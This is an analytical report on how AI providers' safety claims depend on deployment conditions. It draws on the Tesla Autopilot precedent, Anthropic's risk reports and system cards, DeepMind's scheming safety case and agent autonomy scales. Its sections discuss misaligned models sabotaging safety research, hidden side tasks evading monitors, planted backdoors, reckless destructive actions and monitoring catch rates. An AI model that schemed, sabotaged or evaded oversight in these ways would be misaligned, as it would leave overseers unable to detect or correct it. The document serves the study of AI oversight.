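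The dental practice can't do that work. It could buy a finished agent from a vendor that has assessed the whole product, though few vendors publish safety evaluations of their agents.

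## The case that providers must cover foreseeable deployments

Many integrators are more like the dental practice than a company with its own safety engineers, and the providers that sell to them know this. Supporters of a third position think a provider that can predict integrators will exceed a limit therefore has a duty either to make its safety claim cover the agents that exceed the limit or to prevent integrators from exceeding it.

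In the shop example, the provider assumed that the agent has no production credentials. Suppose the provider expects one customer in 30 to paste in a production password anyway. It could test agents that hold such passwords and publish a second, higher figure for their risk. It could also ship a harness that detects the password and stops the run. On this view, it couldn't just forbid production passwords in the manual and keep advertising the figure for customers who comply.

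### The precedent of driver assistance

The clearest precedent is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road throughout. Tesla states in its manual that the steering feature is for highways with a centre divider and no cross traffic. When crash investigators suggested building that limit into the car, Tesla answered that "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This is a conditional safety claim in which the driver has the integrator's role.

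The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the design of Tesla's Autopilot had contributed to a fatal crash in 2016, Fortune (2017) reported. The design let drivers take their eyes off the road for long periods, which was "inconsistent" with Tesla's own warnings. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, later wrote to Tesla that the potential for misuse "requires a system design change to ensure safety", according to IndustryWeek.

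The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 956 crashes. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. NHTSA blamed a mismatch of "weak usage controls and high control authority", which would also describe an agent with broad credentials and no approval steps. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes for which it gives a time. Drivers crashed even while satisfying Tesla's own checks on their attention. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings.

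The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had called for a recall years earlier, according to FreightWaves' *Safety group calls for Tesla recall after NTSB report*. Tesla replied that its monitoring repeatedly reminds drivers to pay attention and disables Autopilot if they ignore the warnings. Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be* reports that NHTSA's engineers called Tesla "an industry outlier" because it let Autopilot operate in situations it was not designed for and did not require drivers to pay attention.

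As with self-driving cars, the precedent is weaker for a provider that supplies only the model, not the whole agent. The provider's customers are also businesses, which can reasonably be expected to read a manual more carefully than a motorist.

### From prediction to duty

If a provider advertises an AI agent that can work for hours without supervision, an integrator that removes the approval steps is doing what the advertisement suggested. NHTSA made this point about the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other carmakers chose words such as "assist" and "team". Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider likewise cannot rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote the excluded use.

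The provider also sees how customers use the model. If it hosts the model, every prompt and tool call passes through its servers, so it can count the runs that exceed two hours. In its own apps, it can see how often users approve an action.

Even without such data, a provider can predict that integrators will grant too much access. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners warn of "privilege creep" in agents, where an account gradually collects permissions that nobody takes away, according to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*. A provider can expect some customers to let this happen without knowing which ones.

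Finally, the provider is often best placed to reduce the harm. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Robin Staes-Polet of the non-profit The Future Society argues that model providers bear particular responsibility because of their expertise and resources. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that it can be more efficient for providers to act. For example, stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data works more reliably in the model itself than through safeguards added by every agent developer. They also warn against making people responsible for risks they cannot practically control.

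This last step is weaker for credentials and firewalls, which the integrator controls. But the provider chooses the default settings of any harness it supplies, and a busy integrator may never change them.

Among AI regulators, the European Commission has gone some way towards this position. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Those that sign it agree to:

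- consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the other software into which people may build the model
- test the model with tools equivalent to those it is likely to have in use
- leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents or switches off a safeguard
- report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold

The last commitment is compatible with a conditional claim, because a provider can report that its case fails under some condition without covering what happens next. The code's safety chapter also deals only with "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. A provider could follow every clause without learning anything about how likely the shop is to lose its customer table. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that these providers must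 consider use in agents, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

### Where the harm occurs

Deployments outside the claim matter a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose integrators run 100,000 agents on a model. In 95 per cent of these deployments, all the conditions hold and the chance of harm over a year is at most 0.1 per cent. In the other 5 per cent, at least one condition fails and the chance of harm is 5 per cent.

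| | Deployments | Chance of harm | Deployments with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions hold | 95,000 | 0.1% | 95 |
| A condition fails | 5,000 | 5% | 250 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.345% | 345 |

The provider's claim of 0.1 per cent is true, yet about 72 per cent of the harm occurs in deployments that it doesn't cover.

If *r* is the chance of harm where the conditions hold, *s* the chance where they fail, and *q* the share of deployments in which they fail, the total risk is (1 − *q*)*r* + *qs*. Halving *r*, which would take a much better model, reduces the total by about 14 per cent, while halving *q* reduces it by about 36 per cent. This result depends on the numbers chosen. With the same *r* and *s*, most of the harm would occur where the conditions hold if they failed in fewer than about 2 per cent of deployments.

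The provider can estimate *r* by testing under its own conditions, as it would for any conditional claim. It can also learn something about *s* by giving test agents a production-style password or removing the approval step. Testing *s* may take fewer trials, because frequent failures show up sooner. But *s* is an average over every way integrators break the conditions, so the provider needs to know which breaches are common.

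The share *q* is harder to estimate. A provider can see from its logs that a run lasted five hours or that a tool connects to a live database. It can learn much less from them about what a credential gives access to, or whether the person approving deletions reads the requests. The provider has no logs for a model that customers download and run themselves.

A model provider may not hear about harm in a customer's deployment. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, while airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to US police. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. Ford had no mechanism for learning of either crash promptly. A model provider, too, would probably not learn that an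 agent had wiped a customer's database unless the customer complained.

So a provider will often know that *q* is well above zero without knowing whether it is 2 per cent or 10. It then knows enough to see that 0.1 per cent alone is misleading as a description of all its customers, but not enough to calculate an accurate total.

### Covering everything foreseeable

Someone with enough imagination can foresee almost any misuse. A provider that had to cover all of it might be able to sell only to a few customers whose systems it had inspected. It could hardly release a model for download, since it can't prevent any misuse afterwards. CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, warns that unclear liability already gives providers little incentive to offer agents that make decisions for consumers, and an open-ended duty would weaken that incentive further.

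Agents also make risks harder to foresee. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises European law for relying on "reasonably foreseeable misuse", because an agent finds paths to its goal that nobody programmed. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that model providers can't fully anticipate the risks of a particular combination of tools and surroundings.

Supporters can answer that the duty depends on predicting what integrators will do, which is much easier than predicting what agents will do. The provider needs to foresee that many agents will hold production passwords, and to test such agents, but it doesn't need to foresee the exact command that wipes a table. The tests will miss some failures, as will the tests behind any conditional claim.

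A more practical duty would cover only common and predictable departures. Suppose that, of the 5,000 deployments in which a condition fails, 3,000 have production credentials, 1,500 have no working approval step and 500 depart in dozens of rarer ways, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm. If the claim covered the two common departures, only 25 of the 345 harmful deployments, about 7 per cent, would remain outside it.

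The provider would then have to raise its published figure from 0.1 to about 0.32 per cent. Describing the existing risk more honestly would not itself make anyone safer, but it would give the provider a commercial reason to lower the figure. If the provider prevented both common departures, so that those 4,500 agents became as safe as the compliant ones, the number of harmful deployments would fall from 345 to about 125.

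The duty should depend on how bad the result of a departure could be as well as how common departures are, because even a rare one may lead to a disaster. The Commission's code similarly scales the required scrutiny to the risk. The duty should also grow with experience, since a new provider can't be expected to predict on launch day what it will learn from its logs a year later. An earlier NHTSA inquiry into Autopilot closed without identifying a safety-related defect trend, and the regulator changed its view only after studying years of further crashes.

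### Careless integrators

If the provider is responsible for production passwords, the shop has less reason to search its files for them. Economists call this moral hazard, and it's a serious objection because the integrator controls many of the best safeguards. The NTSB found that both Ford drivers had relied too much on the automation, so people can become careless when automation seems to protect them.

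However, a duty on the provider need not release the integrator. In one of the Ford crashes, in Philadelphia, the car was travelling at 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone. The NTSB named the impaired and distracted driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, and listed Ford's design as a contributing factor because the system permitted the excessive speed. It recommended that Ford restrict how far drivers can exceed the speed limit in hands-free mode. According to Which?, the UK's competition regulator similarly holds a retailer responsible for its agent's breaches of consumer law even if another company designed the agent.

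A safety claim doesn't compensate the shop, which still loses its customer table and has to explain the loss to its customers, whatever the provider publishes. Separate figures would also preserve the incentive to take care, since an integrator that met every condition could cite 0.1 per cent, while one that didn't could cite only 5 per cent.

Suppose the provider adds a safeguard that halves the chance of harm where a condition fails, from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If integrators became more careless as a result, they would cancel the benefit and return total risk to 0.345 per cent only if the share of deployments with a failed condition rose from 5 to just over 10 per cent. Such a large increase seems unlikely for a safeguard that integrators barely notice. It's more plausible for one that the provider advertises heavily, such as a filter sold as catching every password.

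### Vague documents and missing data

A provider held responsible for predictable breaches of its limits may state fewer limits, or vaguer ones. A critic would find it much harder to show that a deployment breached "use appropriate safeguards" than "no production credentials".

The Commission's draft guidelines treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The Commission also wants providers to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials. The draft isn't binding, and it focuses more on uses such as hiring or education than on passwords and network access, but the same rule could apply to deployment conditions. If a provider stated no limit on credentials, its safety claim would then have to cover agents with any credentials.

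Stopping a provider from avoiding the evidence is harder. Under the Commission's code, a provider must take account of the tools it knows integrators give to similar models, so a provider that doesn't look may have less to test. The code lists collecting information on breaches of use restrictions only as an example of how to monitor a model. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, ask the EU's AI Office to explain what a provider must do about "foreseeable" integration into agents. For cars, the NTSB has recommended that regulators require a system that notifies the manufacturer of serious crashes. A comparable rule for model providers would require them to sample deployments, with their customers' consent, and estimate how often each condition fails.

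## What providers' published safety documents assume about deployment

Nobody can measure how often integrators break a provider's conditions unless the provider has written them down. The obvious places to look are the system card, which a provider publishes with a new model to describe it and report the tests on it, and the risk report, in which the provider argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low.

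Anthropic has published both kinds of document often enough since 2025 to show how its assumptions about deployment have changed. The largest change came between April and June 2026. In April only a few customers had its strongest model, so Anthropic excluded risks from outside use from its argument. In June it released a model of similar strength to everyone.

The argument concerns catastrophes that begin with misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. A typical example is a model that quietly alters the results of safety research, making a later disaster more likely. The online shop's lost customer table is far too small a harm to count, and these documents contain no equivalent of its one-in-10,000 figure. But if a provider states its conditions for any harms, it should do so for catastrophes.

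### From the pilot report to Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2025) made its first such argument in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. It judged the risk very low but not negligible, for four reasons: the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security measures that limited its "affordances" (Anthropic's rough equivalent of "authority"). Anthropic warned that the risk could rise substantially if any of these became much weaker.

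The fourth reason is in effect a deployment condition, but it describes controls at Anthropic. The argument is weaker for a customer that runs the same model without comparable monitoring. The customer can't work out how much weaker, because Anthropic's staff had not agreed on a precise probability and so the claim has no *r* to adjust.

Anthropic's pilot report covers nine pathways to catastrophe. Seven involve Anthropic's own systems, one involves other well-resourced AI developers, and one involves major governments. Anthropic concentrated on its own use and on governments because it expected the model to have the most powerful affordances there. This is a sensible way to search for catastrophes, but it assumes that no other customer gives an agent as much authority.

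Anthropic was more exact about models, specifying that the argument covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Customers can check whether their model is covered by its name. A list of covered tools and permissions would be almost as easy to use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explicitly links risk to deployment with two examples. If models could not reliably do complex technical work, and people heavily reviewed what they did, Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely. If models routinely did such work with very little oversight, as senior technical staff do, Anthropic would consider serious harm "highly plausible". Approval steps and autonomy therefore matter a great deal to the conclusion. However, the examples differ in the model's ability as well as in the amount of oversight, so they don't show how much either contributes. A company whose staff check one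 agent action in twenty couldn't use them to work out where its own deployment falls between the two.

Anthropic acknowledged in February that it knew less about how outsiders used its models than about how it used them itself. It expected substantial use by the public, governments and large technology companies, including other frontier AI developers.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Claude Mythos Preview, repeated the two examples in softer words, describing the concern under little oversight only as "higher". It also narrowed the scope by excluding "honest mistakes", whereas the February scope had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The April argument therefore does not cover an agent that wrecks something important through carelessness, however much authority the agent had.

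Two statements in the April update come close to formal deployment conditions:

- Anthropic had not released the model for general access. It considered this enough of a reduction in risk to leave out every pathway based on outside use.
- The model had no permission to manage access controls, although Anthropic's staff used it extensively as an autonomous agent.

The first assumption matters a lot because, if it holds, the analysis can exclude a whole class of risks. The second matters much less. Anthropic conceded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under discussion, and that limited affordances alone were not enough to rule out any pathway.

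Something else had to support the conclusion, and Anthropic divided it into two questions: would the model attempt harm, and would monitoring and security stop it? In symbols, the risk is P(attempt) × P(success | attempt). A customer gets roughly the first factor along with the model, but the second depends on Anthropic's own controls, such as sandboxes, automated review of transcripts and AI-assisted checks on code changes. Suppose the chance of an attempt is one in 1,000 and one attempt in 100 gets past those controls. The risk is then one in 100,000. If half of all attempts would succeed at a customer with weaker controls, its risk is one in 2,000, fifty times as high with the same model. (These numbers are invented.)

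The second factor has also become more important. In 2025, part of the reassurance was that Opus 4 became unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. By April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days.

### What replaced the limited release

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners. The reason given in April for ignoring outside use no longer applied, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two configurations again included the pathways through other AI developers and major governments.

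The new case starts with Anthropic's view that the model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to undermine a customer's research or a government's decisions. Anthropic rated this as moderate reassurance. It relied on "a few very lightweight assessments" to check whether the model would behave differently when working for such customers. It said that limited visibility into government use made realistic testing harder, so it could not be confident of catching a hidden behaviour that an attacker had planted through the training data.

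The rest of the case depends on what customers do. For AI developers, Anthropic pointed to its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models. Fable 5 also had classifiers, automated filters that detect certain kinds of request, to make it less useful for that work. Anthropic explained that enforcing the terms through classifiers avoids helping the companies most willing to break them. The provider assumed that some customers would ignore its terms and built a safeguard for that case, much as supporters of the third position would want.

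Anthropic only predicted that governments would give its models more limited and restricted roles than it does itself. Its reasons were that governments are generally slow to adopt new technology and that AI models don't have a reputation for high reliability. It rated this as moderate reassurance too. The assumption will become less safe as models improve, since officials will have reason to trust more reliable models with larger roles. An agency breaks no rule by giving an agent broad access to its systems, and it gets no warning that its use no longer matches Anthropic's assumption.

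Anthropic's last reason was that the people operating an agent would probably notice steps towards serious harm, from the model's visible reasoning or from actions that were clumsy or hard to explain. It called this reason weak because it can monitor other organisations much less well than it can monitor itself. An integrator can act on this reason by keeping the reasoning text and having someone read it.

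In April the argument relied on a fact that Anthropic controlled and anyone could check, but by June much of it relied on forecasts of customers' behaviour. Those forecasts may well be right, but they cover only two kinds of customer. A bank, a power company and the online shop all fall outside both pathways.

The August 2026 Risk Report kept the two outside pathways. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The August report argues that outside use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative than Anthropic's own. Anthropic can count requests on its servers, but it can much less easily observe whether customers are conservative.

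Its more detailed argument, which is about use in its own offices, is that a misaligned model would probably have to try more than once to cause a catastrophe, that many of the attempts would pass through monitored systems, and that staff would notice at least one and step in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes ten independent attempts, that 90 per cent of its activity is monitored, and that the monitor catches half of the attempts in that activity. The chance of catching at least one attempt is 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or about 99.7 per cent. If a customer monitors only a tenth of its agent's activity with an equally good monitor, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the first attempt does irreversible damage, only the chance of catching that attempt matters, which is 45 per cent in the provider's offices and 5 per cent at the customer.

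The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts the argument even for Anthropic. One objection is that a dangerous model's behaviour might not look very different from the misbehaviour Anthropic already detects and tolerates. Another is that Anthropic didn't notice that models in one of its tests had open internet access until it did a large review afterwards.

### Conditions that stay implicit

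Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 kept the August report's assessments of individual pathways and its claim that catastrophic harm would probably be mitigated. But some of the new evidence depends on conditions inside Anthropic that a customer could easily miss.

LinuxArena, for example, tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor catching it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 13.9 per cent with it. Mythos Preview succeeded in 15 per cent either way, but against a weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more capable of undermining the company's current oversight, partly because it had upgraded the monitor from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. A customer that still uses the older monitor, or has none, cannot rely on that conclusion.

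Anthropic's staff also saw fewer reckless actions from Mythos 5.1 than from some earlier models. They attributed this to better alignment and stronger internal controls on destructive tool use, but did not say how much each contributed. The shop would get the better-aligned model but would have to build its own controls.

A model update can also create new work for the integrator. Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify. If the shop's harness relied on the model to judge whether a request really came from a manager, the shop should reconsider that arrangement before switching, because the same permissions would carry a different risk under the new model.

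### One model in two configurations

The split between Fable and Mythos is the clearest case of a condition that Anthropic enforces itself. The two configurations have the same weights (the numbers that training produces) and differ only in the safeguards around the model.

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and picks out anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second model then determines, partly from the probe's result, whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, requests the system flags go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. The classifiers fired consistently in every cyber evaluation Anthropic tried, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

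That conclusion depends entirely on the classifiers, which Anthropic runs on its own servers. An integrator can't switch them off by misconfiguring a firewall, so it has little to prove about its own deployment. Anthropic says that getting around the classifiers is extremely difficult but not impossible. The fallback complicates testing because, as Anthropic noted in June, Fable's behaviour is generally a mixture of two models' behaviour. An integrator that tests its agent only on requests that don't trigger the classifiers has tested only one of the two models.

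The classifiers screen for dangerous subjects, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They don't measure how much authority an agent has, so there is no reason to expect them to flag a coding agent that holds a production password and runs a badly written database repair. The split between Fable and Mythos does not by itself limit any of the six kinds of condition.

Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities, runs on Mythos 5.1. Only vetted people and organisations have direct access to that model, but every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security. Anthropic can offer the less restricted model this widely because it controls how the product uses it. The product suggests patches, and a person reviews them. Since Anthropic is also the integrator here, it can build the conditions its safety claims depend on into the product.

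Even a condition under the provider's control can fail without customers noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the August report's disclosure that the biological classifiers had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The internet access that thezvi mentions had a similar cause. Someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If the provider can miss such failures in its own work, an integrator's assurance that "the network is closed" is also worth checking.

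### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they praise the safety case as unusually explicit about its structure and evidence, but they could not determine what deployment it covers.

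DeepMind limits the case to "internal deployment" without saying which teams will use the model, for what, or under what oversight. The reviewers could not tell whether the phrase means DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. DeepMind also left the term "AI model" unclear and did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own thresholds for severe harm, such as losses above $1 billion. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research.

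DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running, to cause severe harm. It says Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these and so can't cause severe harm. To support the stealth requirement, DeepMind claims that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth.

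The reviewers respond by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither accident involved stealth, and in both the damage came through privileged access to important systems after ordinary controls had failed.

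CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also object that neither incident involved sabotage. But a scheming model could submit an equally harmful update, and if it looked like an honest mistake, it would only have to pass the checks that the accidental one passed. The claim that the model is unable to cause severe harm therefore depends on nobody giving it permissions that let one bad change reach millions of machines.

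The reviewers also ask how long the case stays valid. It relies on the model lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes a product more useful. The reviewers want DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. Because the case is for internal deployment, it does not cover an agent run by an integrator outside Google.

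### What an integrator could check

An integrator can check its agent's settings to see whether the agent can change access controls, and the terms of service to see whether Anthropic excludes its business. It has no comparable way to check whether it is "conservative" enough or whether its monitoring is as good as Anthropic's. Anthropic also redacts parts of its risk reports for security and commercial reasons, so some details of the controls behind its conclusions may not be public.

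The AI Agent Index found that companies that build agents rarely publish their own safety tests, so their customers have to rely mostly on providers' safety documents. The conditions in these documents vary widely in how much the safety conclusion depends on them and in how easily an integrator could tell that it had broken one.

| Provider | Condition | Where it appears | Does the safety conclusion depend on it? | Could an integrator tell if it failed? |
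|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Monitoring and security limit the model's authority | 2025 pilot report | Yes, as one of four main reasons | No, there is no stated level to compare with |
| Anthropic | People closely review the model's work | February 2026 risk report | Partly, since less oversight makes harm more likely | Only in extreme cases |
| Anthropic | The model is not generally available | April 2026 update | Yes, all pathways through outside use are left out | Yes, the release is public |
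| Anthropic | The model cannot manage access controls | April 2026 update | A little, since limited authority alone rules out no pathway | Yes, from the agent's permissions |
| Anthropic | Other AI developers do not use the model to build competing ones | June 2026 system card | Yes, rated moderate | Yes, from the terms of service |
| Anthropic | Governments give the model limited roles | June 2026 system card | Yes, rated moderate | No, there is no stated limit |
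| Anthropic | Operators notice harmful behaviour | June 2026 system card | A little, rated weak | Partly, by checking whether anyone reads the reasoning text |
| Anthropic | Classifiers catch cyber requests to Fable 5.1 | September 2026 system card | Yes, for the claim of no more cyber help than Opus 4.8 | Rarely, since Anthropic runs them |
| Google DeepMind | The model is in "internal deployment" | Safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes outside Google, but the limits inside it are unclear |

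## Whether autonomy levels can state the limits precisely

An integrator can't check whether its use of a model is "conservative", because nobody has said where conservative use ends. An autonomy level seems like an easy replacement for the term, since a provider could write "no higher than level 3" and an integrator could compare its agent with a published scale.

Engineers have graded machines by level of autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The best-known scale today grades driving automation, and several authors have adapted it for AI agents.

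### What a driving level leaves out

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels by who is supposed to do what while the system is on:

- **Level 0:** A person does all the driving.
- **Level 1:** The system steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2:** The system does both, while the driver watches the road and responds to hazards.
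- **Level 3:** The system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person takes over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** The system also handles its own failures, for example by pulling over, but still only under certain conditions.
- **Level 5:** The system does all this anywhere a typical driver could go.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it designed the system, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. The level doesn't change with how people behave, so someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 system drives still counts as the person ready to take over. One car can offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 parking, so the level depends on which feature is on.

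Below Level 5, the level does not indicate where a driving feature works. A Level 4 system may cover a few slow streets or a whole motorway network. SAE International describes the levels as independent of such restrictions, so a manufacturer also has to state the operational design domain, meaning the conditions it designed the feature for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes every feature by both its level and its domain, and ISO has a separate standard for specifying the domain.

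SAE International also warns against using a feature's level to conclude that it is unsafe. *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), a blog post by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, imagines two vehicles that both qualify as Level 4. One pulls over every kilometre and waits for a driver to get it moving again, while the other is a robotaxi that never fails inside its area. Koopman argues that a Level 2 car that does only what the definition requires is unlikely to be safe, because people supervise automation badly and the car therefore also needs effective driver monitoring.

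SAE International calls its levels of driving automation nominal, meaning that the numbers name the levels without ranking them. A rule that allows only "Level 3 or below" could therefore exclude the safer car. At Level 3, a person absorbed in a film may get a few seconds' warning to take over, or none if something on the car visibly breaks. Koopman suggests that one way to make a Level 3 car safe is to build it as a Level 4 car.

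### Five roles for the user

The most developed scale for AI agents also grades roles. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to act without its user's involvement. They imagine one agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, and give it one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels, and only the user's role changes:

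- **L1, operator:** The user plans and directs the work. The agent may suggest a search query or a line of code, but it acts only when the user asks or agrees.
- **L2, collaborator:** The user and the agent divide the tasks between them. The user can edit the agent's plan and output, and can take over at any time.
- **L3, consultant:** The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences along the way. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
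- **L4, approver:** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval.
- **L5, observer:** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability because a developer can choose one without changing the other. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from "agency", which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. A developer who wants to reduce risk can therefore adjust either autonomy or agency.

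Other researchers treat autonomy as a measure of capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines it as how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without help, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. On a capability scale, an agent's level can rise because the provider released a better model, even if the integrator changed nothing. A limit of "level 3" therefore means little unless the provider names the scale.

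The L4 definition has a gap that matters for safety claims because, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. The online shop avoids this problem for deletions because its harness holds every one, regardless of the model's assessment.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. In this report's terms, the applicant would usually be the integrator:

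1. The integrator submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This is modelled on a safety case, but argues only that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher.
2. The certifier runs its own private tests. It could be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company.
3. If the agent passes, the certifier issues a certificate for that combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If it fails, the integrator can revise the agent or the case and try again.
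4. The certificate stays with the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.
5. When the integrator changes a tool or the environment, it has to renew the certificate. Minor changes could get a quicker review.

Testers could use the certificate to decide what to focus on. They might examine long-term planning in an L4 or L5 agent, and how an L2 or L3 agent decides when to ask for help. The certificate could also help people combine agents. A system made only of L1 agents would stall because every agent would be waiting for instructions, while one made only of L5 agents would be hard to steer or audit.

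A provider could require a certificate of an agent's autonomy level as a deployment condition. But the certificate is valid only for stated tools and a stated environment, so the level is just one of the limits it lists. Adding a tool that can change a database would invalidate the certificate even if the user's role stayed the same.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold T, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until the agent reaches T. The help it needed determines its level. An agent that completes 80 per cent of tasks alone and 95 per cent with approvals is L5 if T is 75 per cent and L4 if T is 90 per cent.

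A more serious weakness of the test as support for a safety claim is that it measures how much help an agent needs. A weak agent needs a lot of help, so it could get a reassuring L2 rating even if nothing in its harness stopped it from acting alone.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its agents at L2 on Mirsky's six-level autonomy scale, although they could send email, run shell commands and manage files on their own. They fell short of L3 because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to a person. A limit of "L2 or below" would therefore admit these agents but exclude ones that can reliably hand over such tasks.

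### Other ways to grade an agent

Several researchers have added measurements to capture what a single scale misses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change in its environment), goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale adapts the SAE levels. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score A.3 for autonomy, out of a possible A.5. AlphaGo scores E.1 for efficacy and Claude scores E.3, because AlphaGo can affect only a game while Claude can operate a computer.

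The efficacy score comes from a grid that combines the agent's level of impact, from observation only to comprehensive, with its type of environment. The environment can be simulated, mediated (where the agent can affect the world only through people) or physical. An agent with constrained impact scores E.1 in a simulation and E.3 in the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grid only as initial guidance. They note that new tools can change an agent's profile even when the underlying model stays the same, and they favour reassessing each deployment regularly.

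Their scores depend on someone's judgement, whereas Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, grade an agent from its code without running it. They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact (the available actions and the environment) and three concern oversight (how agents interact, when they consult a person, and what the system records). In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, one setting determines whether an agent always waits for human input, waits only when it is about to finish, or never waits.

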